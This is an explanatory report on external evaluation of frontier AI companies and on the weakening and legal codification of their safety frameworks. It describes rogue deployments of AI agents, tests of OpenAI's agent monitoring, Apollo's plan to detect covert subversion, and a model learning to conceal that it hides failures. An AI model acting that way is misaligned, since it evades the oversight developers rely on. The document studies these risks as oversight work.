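A reviewer starts with the developer's document and judges whether the evidence in it is good enough. METR first did this for Anthropic in October 2025, with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by AI models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a similar review in March 2026, so METR could also judge whether the company had withheld too much from the public.

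In its next review, in May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with the case for it. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

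METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with the employee survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. Even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low. The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, since one table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

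Five of the 16 employees initially chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Selective follow-up is a problem even if every conversation is fair. If some employees overestimate the model by mistake and others underestimate it, a company that rechecks only the alarming answers will correct the overestimates and leave the underestimates. The final result will then make the model look safer than the employees really think it is.

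METR also found a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if a model did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that dangerous automation would come to AI research first.

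If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use doesn't exist before a release, so if Anthropic had relied on the same survey to decide whether to release the model, its case would have been much weaker than the one METR eventually had.

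Anthropic told METR that the employee who never answered directly "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey and wrote a second version of the review without that complaint. Both versions include the objections to the survey's design and to the argument.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, so its review gave Anthropic no reason to restrict Opus 4.6. The review also came too late to affect the release. Anthropic released the model in February, and METR officially began its review on 6 March and published the result on 8 May. The review didn't cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had by then.

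Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. That would be a large improvement, because readers can't treat the published reviews as a fair sample if companies can block others.

### The second look at automated research

METR had much better evidence when it reviewed the same subject in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, interviewing staff and studying internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models that were more capable than any the public had seen.

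METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate ranged more widely, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

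The unreleased models mattered a lot to this finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone with scores only for public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The internal scores, which no outside test of a released model would have provided, made that hard to believe.

Staff estimates of their own productivity were weaker evidence. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, so METR's doubts about the May survey also apply to them.

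METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, used this access to check the August verdict. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Anthropic had said those models hadn't crossed its early-warning threshold for AI research, but METR thought they plausibly already had.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its existing models' performance. The day before it amended the prospectus, Anthropic had put Mythos 5.2 below the threshold in that model's system card, though it called the assessment uncertain.

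Anthropic had already warned in an earlier amendment that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, so METR may have mainly confirmed what the company was beginning to conclude. The change didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more thoroughly by the time it reached this threshold. Those duties concern internal work, so they didn't naturally lead to a halt in releases.

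### What the redactions cost

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR.

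The best explanation of a speed-up is also the best guide to copying it, which is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from everyone outside the company. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the full version and state whether it agreed. This second opinion would be valuable because METR reported disagreements within its own team, and some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

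### One examination of four companies

A review of a company's risk report covers only the subjects the company chose to write about. METR chose the subject itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of a *rogue deployment* at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

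Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited step-by-step reasoning. Each also shared confidential information about the models' abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and its pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts to disclose, and then wrote a public report about all four.

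METR grouped the evidence by whether the agents could do harm, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have left the exercise without METR disclosing that it had left. A company that expected an embarrassing result would have had the most reason to leave. If several companies left this way over the years, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it was.

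METR is unusually frank about the other limits. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided comparing companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and didn't consider important to the main question. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced these decisions and the terms it agreed to.

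Evaluators can also attack a company's internal defences. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test its monitoring of AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers saw internal code and documents, worked with an escort, and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

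This work had a more direct effect than METR's reviews of Anthropic because it led OpenAI to announce fixes. A short follow-up test by the evaluators could have confirmed that the fixes worked.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. The two companies' arrangements were very different.

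CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the third tier, and six of its staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they have company laptops and offices, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

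OpenAI signed its agreements in November. They are pilots with a separate scope for each evaluator:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
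| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Public reporting is part of OpenAI's plan, within agreed terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Nothing about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally |
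| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, which suggests a longer commitment.

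OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators disappointed many safety researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

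OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators still get considerable access. According to ITPro, it can include source code, training data, unfinished models and discussions with the engineers responsible, depending on the evaluation. A team doing a well-chosen narrow study could also find more than a team with unrestricted access but no time to look closely.

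A more serious gap is that none of the four agreements is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz points out. An evaluator could do excellent work on one training run without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen the right evidence, or whether leadership had overruled it. Those are among the first things outsiders would need to check to find out whether a company applies its safety framework.

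Some of these checks would be simple. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the company's claim that it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. An evaluator with access to planning documents and computing logs could probably confirm both dates without revealing anything about how the model works.

### Apollo's four claims

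Apollo has divided its question about covert behaviour at OpenAI into four claims that evidence could support or contradict:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting people's intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

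The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is good evidence only if the monitors work well. Suppose a model has made three attempts, and monitoring has the same independent chance of catching each one. If that chance is 90%, the probability of missing all three is 0.1%. At 50% it is 12.5%, and at 10% it is about 73%.

Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to assess scheming, so evaluators should also study unfinished versions, the training tasks and their rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. For instance, the records might show that a model got high rewards for hiding failures and that the developer removed only the most obvious cases. The finished model might then behave well in tests because it had learned to conceal that it hides failures.

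Apollo has also set rules for reporting its conclusions. It will publish its methods and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess, and it can explain how redactions affect readers' ability to judge its findings. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

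The rule about conversations protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks and gossip. But an employee's account matters most when the company would rather not confirm it, such as when someone skipped a safety check. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal makes the rule more acceptable, as long as Apollo can describe the subject clearly enough that readers understand what is missing.

Apollo's four months will end in March 2027 if they began when OpenAI announced the agreements. Until Apollo reports, outsiders will know only what it plans to examine.

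### Can a chosen evaluator be independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what evaluators examine, or let it set different terms for each evaluator.

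Some evaluators' financial ties to developers are less obvious. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research, so losing that access could hurt METR. Goodfire's interests are harder to separate from OpenAI's. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and was turned down, and he thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work.

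Social ties can have a similar effect, because evaluators and safety staff often know one another, share the same worries and depend on each other's goodwill. METR's explanation of why it left out some unflattering claims shows how such ties can affect a report without anyone acting in bad faith.

METR has repeatedly published criticism of the companies it works with. In May it rejected the reasoning behind Anthropic's claim, and in November it disputed the company's conclusion about a threshold. This is good evidence that METR can disagree in public, but weaker evidence about what it leaves out, because readers never see the claims it decided not to make.

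Evaluators also have rules against conflicts of interest. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These rules can remove financial conflicts, but evaluators still need the developer to invite them back. Someone else could issue the invitations, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has the power to do for risk reports.

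Companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and evaluators can be targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify strict security for devices and documents, but they don't obviously justify letting the company decide which employees an evaluator may meet.

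### Small teams and no veto

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more enthusiastic in the same article, and calls Anthropic's decision to grant the access the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

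Krell's arithmetic is hard to dispute if evaluators have to sample at random. Suppose three of a company's 1,000 incident records reveal a serious problem. A team that reads 100 records at random has about a 73% chance of missing all three. It will do much better if somebody tells it where to look, so unrestricted conversations with employees matter a lot to a small team.

AI can help outside evaluators read the records, but not reliably yet. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had only six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Such results can still help if people check the most important ones against the original records.

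These agreements don't let outside evaluators stop a release, however large their team is. Their influence depends on whether the company is willing to act, or on how investors, customers and officials respond to the findings. So far, outside work has more clearly led to fixes than to delays. OpenAI patched the flaws that METR and Redwood found, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's August conclusion didn't delay Mythos 5.2.

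A company could give outside evaluators more influence over a release without giving them a veto. It could promise to wait for their findings before the release and to publish an answer to each serious objection. The evaluators would then affect the decision while there was still time to change it, and an executive who overruled them would have to explain why. If METR had to approve every release, companies would have more reason to put pressure on it and might blame it when something went wrong.

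### Levels of assurance

Terms such as "independent assessment" and "deep access" can describe anything from a few days of testing to months inside a company. Researchers who want rigorous audits of frontier developers have therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels. These range from AAL-1, which involves an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, which involves continuous verification that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

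Anthropic's tiers specify what an evaluator may see and publish, while these assurance levels are meant to indicate how much readers can rely on the conclusion. An evaluator with employee-level access could still provide weak assurance if it had no time to check the records or no way to detect false ones.

METR's May review relied on Anthropic's summaries of its conversations with employees, so it couldn't have provided the highest level of assurance. Apollo's pilot has a fixed length, and OpenAI must approve the people Apollo meets. METR's embedded team at Anthropic could come closer to continuous checking, but it would still need independent ways to confirm that the company's logs were complete. Even the highest level of assurance couldn't guarantee that a model was safe, because an honest company with complete records can still misjudge what its model can do.

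A framework could link these levels to its capability thresholds. For example, a company might require a time-limited audit for a model that gives novices some help, and continuous verification for one that could automate the company's research. Misjudging the second model would be more dangerous, and the company would also have a stronger commercial reason to misjudge it.

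## When a standard is weakened, broken or made law

A company that writes its own safety standard can also rewrite it. This matters little while the standard is easy to follow, but much more once it requires a delay that could make the company lose its lead, or security that nobody yet knows how to build. The company must then choose whether to keep the standard or weaken it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its leaders saw a reasonable chance of facing that choice within two years.

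### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's original policy said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities advanced faster than the company's safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Later versions called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risk acceptable.

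The pledge always had an exception, which the second version widened. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed this if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

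Version 3.0 removed the pledge and split the rest of the policy into what Anthropic plans to do on its own and what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if safeguards weren't ready | No commitment |
| Protection for known biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same or better |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the industry |
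| Model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that the risks are acceptable | Threshold removed |
| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | Adds a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had none. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

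Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends stronger measures than Anthropic itself plans to take, so the plan may not achieve what the company thinks safety requires. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon, Anthropic would extend its ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It recommends that developers go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers wouldn't become much more likely to succeed, which would probably require security against states.

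Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should. But any company may do that, with or without a policy.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the critics' answer

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says this mostly didn't happen, partly because it couldn't show clearly that a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The US government had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the higher safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

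Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

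This is the most convincing of the reasons because it reflects badly on the company that gives it. But it doesn't clearly support removing the pause. If staff can't judge a model calmly when a pause depends on their verdict, the company could have somebody else judge it instead. Removing the pause should make the risk reports more honest, but it also means that a bad result no longer triggers much, and the point of the standard was to decide in advance what a bad result would trigger.

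Karnofsky expects gentler pressure to work. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, which he thinks Anthropic wouldn't have achieved otherwise. In his view, this worked because the goal was public, ambitious and achievable, not because anyone expected training to stop. The higher goals weren't achievable, so staff could only make long-shot bets or hope the deadline was far away. The new roadmap is meant to set more goals like the jailbreak one.

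Many critics were more concerned with whether Anthropic was free to adopt the new policy than with whether it was sensible. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. A third objects that the debate had ignored how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make.

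Karnofsky replies that he always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitment was binding. That concession seems to settle much of the dispute. The exception shows that the written pledge was conditional, but a company that lets people believe it made a firmer pledge, and benefits from that belief, can't fairly complain when they hold it to the firmer pledge.

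Williams and Freund were negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Other leading companies had also weakened their pledges by July 2026, though this doesn't show that they were following Anthropic.

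### The argument from marginal risk

Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's competitor clause depend on much the same reasoning. The clause, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lets OpenAI relax its requirements under certain conditions if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Other companies have related provisions. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework began to allow comparison with competitors in version 3.0, and that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

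Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some competitor will go ahead without the safeguard, whatever this company does.
2. The competitor's model already creates the danger, so holding back this company's model would prevent little harm.
3. Holding back would also do some damage, because a careful company would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models.
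4. Therefore the company should go ahead.

The claim about competitors is plausible but hard to check in advance. Karnofsky is confident that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The training pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, so they give little evidence of what would happen if a leading company stopped for a year.

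How much harm a company prevents by holding back depends on the kind of harm, and for misuse it may well be little. Suppose five companies offer the hypothetical model that makes weapon attacks five times as likely to succeed. Four have strong safeguards and one has none. Attackers will use the unprotected model, which adds 80 expected deaths a year. If the other four companies drop their safeguards one by one, the figure stays at 80, so none of them has to report any added risk.

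But suppose a regulator later forces the careless company to add strong safeguards. If the other four had kept theirs, the added deaths would fall from 80 to 8 (assuming the same attackers fail at every company). If all four had dropped theirs, each decision would have been harmless at the time, but the figure would now stay at 80 until all five companies had strong safeguards.

Mistakes can also start this process. If each of the five companies has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a competitor lacks comparable safeguards, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will make this mistake. Once that company relaxes its safeguards, the others can correctly conclude that a competitor lacks comparable ones. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first should make such mistakes rarer, and its promise to stay more protective than the competitor should slow the decline. The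 clause's conditions don't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards when the competitor improves, but such a requirement would be easy to add.

The claim that holding back prevents little is wrong for harm from a company's own misbehaving models, because another company's carelessness doesn't make this company's model any less likely to escape its sandbox. Suppose each of five companies has a 1% yearly chance of losing control of a model with irreversible results. The chance that at least one does in a given year is about 4.9%. If one company stops, it falls to about 3.9%.

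The argument then has to rest on the benefits of the company continuing to compete. In this case, the careful company would have to make the other four about a quarter safer, through its research or by setting an example, just to cancel the risk it adds. That might be true of some company in some year, but it is a much bigger claim than "someone else would have done it anyway", and a company should have to defend it with evidence. Anthropic's policy requires something similar, since its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the comparison with competitors played a major part in a decision to proceed.

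Critics also dispute how much of the political situation a company may treat as fixed. Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would probably look like a false alarm, because the company couldn't prove the danger. One LessWrong commenter answers that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, so Anthropic should say loudly that a pause would be possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective action, it should push harder for strong regulation.

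### Late tests, missing reports and disappearing thresholds

Anthropic has published one of the few detailed accounts of a company falling short of its own standard. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It had also changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, and in one area it hadn't designed the tests to establish the promised sixfold safety margin. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

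Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. The poor elicitation seems much more serious than the missed deadline, because it could have hidden a dangerous capability. The company began tracking such gaps systematically. It responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval between tests, saying that the extra three days had improved their quality. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the company loosened a rule after breaking it.

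Other companies' silence is not evidence that they did better. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments clearly breached them by never publishing a framework, and they faced few consequences.

xAI's case shows how hard it can be to tell a breach from a revision. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. (It published a card the following month.) Its draft framework from February had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. So xAI can say that it never crossed a threshold in its final policy, while a critic can say that the threshold vanished just after the model had crossed it.

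The August version was weaker in other ways. xAI had promised outside red-teaming of its safeguards, but now said only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but now said only that it "may" do so.

Google DeepMind also loosened some of its wording. Version 2.0 of its framework defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research using the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace. Version 3.0 left out the number and the dates. The company also stopped naming the three internal councils involved in governance, referring instead to an "appropriate governance function".

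Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes at either company. Some may have been improvements, since an early threshold can be badly chosen and a company's private practice can get stricter while its public document gets vaguer. Outsiders can't tell without an explanation. Anthropic's rewrite removed far more than either of these revisions, but it was also the best explained.

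### How the frameworks scored

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to measure what these documents commit companies to. It scores each framework on 65 criteria, grouped into four areas of equal weight. Scores range from 0% for a criterion the framework doesn't mention to 100%, with 25% for a partial treatment with few details and 75% for a substantial one with minor gaps. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance, and two of them checked their colleagues' scores for consistency.

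Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

| Area | Median | Best company | If one company matched the best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

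A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. This suggests that many of the low scores come from companies' choices rather than a lack of known methods. Risk analysis is the exception, because even the combined best practices score only 39% on it.

None of the twelve frameworks had a real process for finding kinds of risk it didn't already list, and nine scored zero on this. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate in terms an outsider could check. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

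The benchmark for these scores comes from industries that had decades to develop their practices, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it failed to meet two-thirds of an agreed standard. The study also measures what a framework contains, not how good it is, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which still included the pledge to pause.

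The method gives firm promises higher scores than phrases like "may consider", which makes sense for a document that outsiders want to enforce. But a company can improve its score by making promises it later abandons, as Anthropic's pledge illustrates. Breaking a promise has to carry serious consequences imposed from outside the company.

### What the laws require

California was the first American state to make such standards law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves the content largely to them. The law also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take a similar approach. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

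| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report to the AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
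| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |

The American laws therefore don't forbid a release just because it is dangerous. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, so a release is unlawful only if the company has promised not to make it. A company that promises to pause at a threshold takes on a legal risk that a company with no such promise avoids. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

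California's fines are also small. If delaying a launch by a month would cost a company $100 million, it would save $99 million by breaking its promise, even if it were certain to pay the state's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. Deterrence would have to come from embarrassment, or from lawsuits and customers reacting to the finding of a violation. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the European maximum is $600 million, which would outweigh the cost of the delay even if the company had only a 50% chance of paying it.

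*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al.), the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence. It would therefore be unfair to judge the law only as a deterrent. Evidence from companies, checked by officials, should help legislators avoid acting so early that they entrench bad rules or so late that they leave people exposed to serious harm.

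Much depends on how California decides which companies SB 53 covers, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials sort incident reports. If a two-page framework listing what a company "may" do is enough, the state will have little to verify. If officials get hundreds of trivial reports, they may miss a serious one, such as a report that a model broke into someone else's database. The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

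Few people understand this work, and they move between employers. Since finishing their work on the report, one of its authors has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean the people checking a company may know its staff well or hope to work there.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

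Anthropic and OpenAI both address their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic's is called the Frontier Compliance Framework. In his response to Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has shown it will submit one document for the law and a different one "for real".

There are innocent reasons for the split. Anthropic says it wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it cares about most. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the compliance framework. A company with only one document might also remove every ambitious goal from it to avoid being fined for missing one.

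Still, the split lets a company put the minimum in its legal document and save the promises that impress recruits and customers for the voluntary one. If it broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary document, it could argue that the law didn't apply. Mowshowitz's objection is stronger for companies that care less about safety, since he doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to.

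A regulator could reduce the problem without forcing companies to merge the documents by asking each company to list every safeguard that appears in only one of them and explain why. If a company considers a safeguard necessary to prevent a catastrophe but won't commit to it legally, the public ought to know.

### The White House accord and Amodei's five principles

Federal rules are still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still bring some companies up to the standard of others, since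 several frameworks in the grading study had little or no internal audit or board oversight.

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress go further, with legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors without people), and pacing the frontier of AI. The first three would require every developer to do things that the leading companies already do. The last two would limit how fast a company may develop AI, as the voluntary pledges to pause were supposed to do.

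This fits the argument behind Anthropic's rewrite. If competition keeps one company from slowing down alone, a law that slows all of them removes that excuse, at least within the United States. Critics can also fairly judge Anthropic's sincerity by whether it supports such a law, because it couldn't blame competitors for its own failure to support a rule that would bind them too.

Mowshowitz supports the call for independently audited risk assessments but asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they were good enough. Without an answer, a company could satisfy the law with a document that convinced nobody. He has the same worry about testing. The major developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

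Amodei also says that a federal law should set a minimum standard that states are free to exceed "in most areas". The draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress would override some state laws, so how much freedom states would keep depends on which areas he means.

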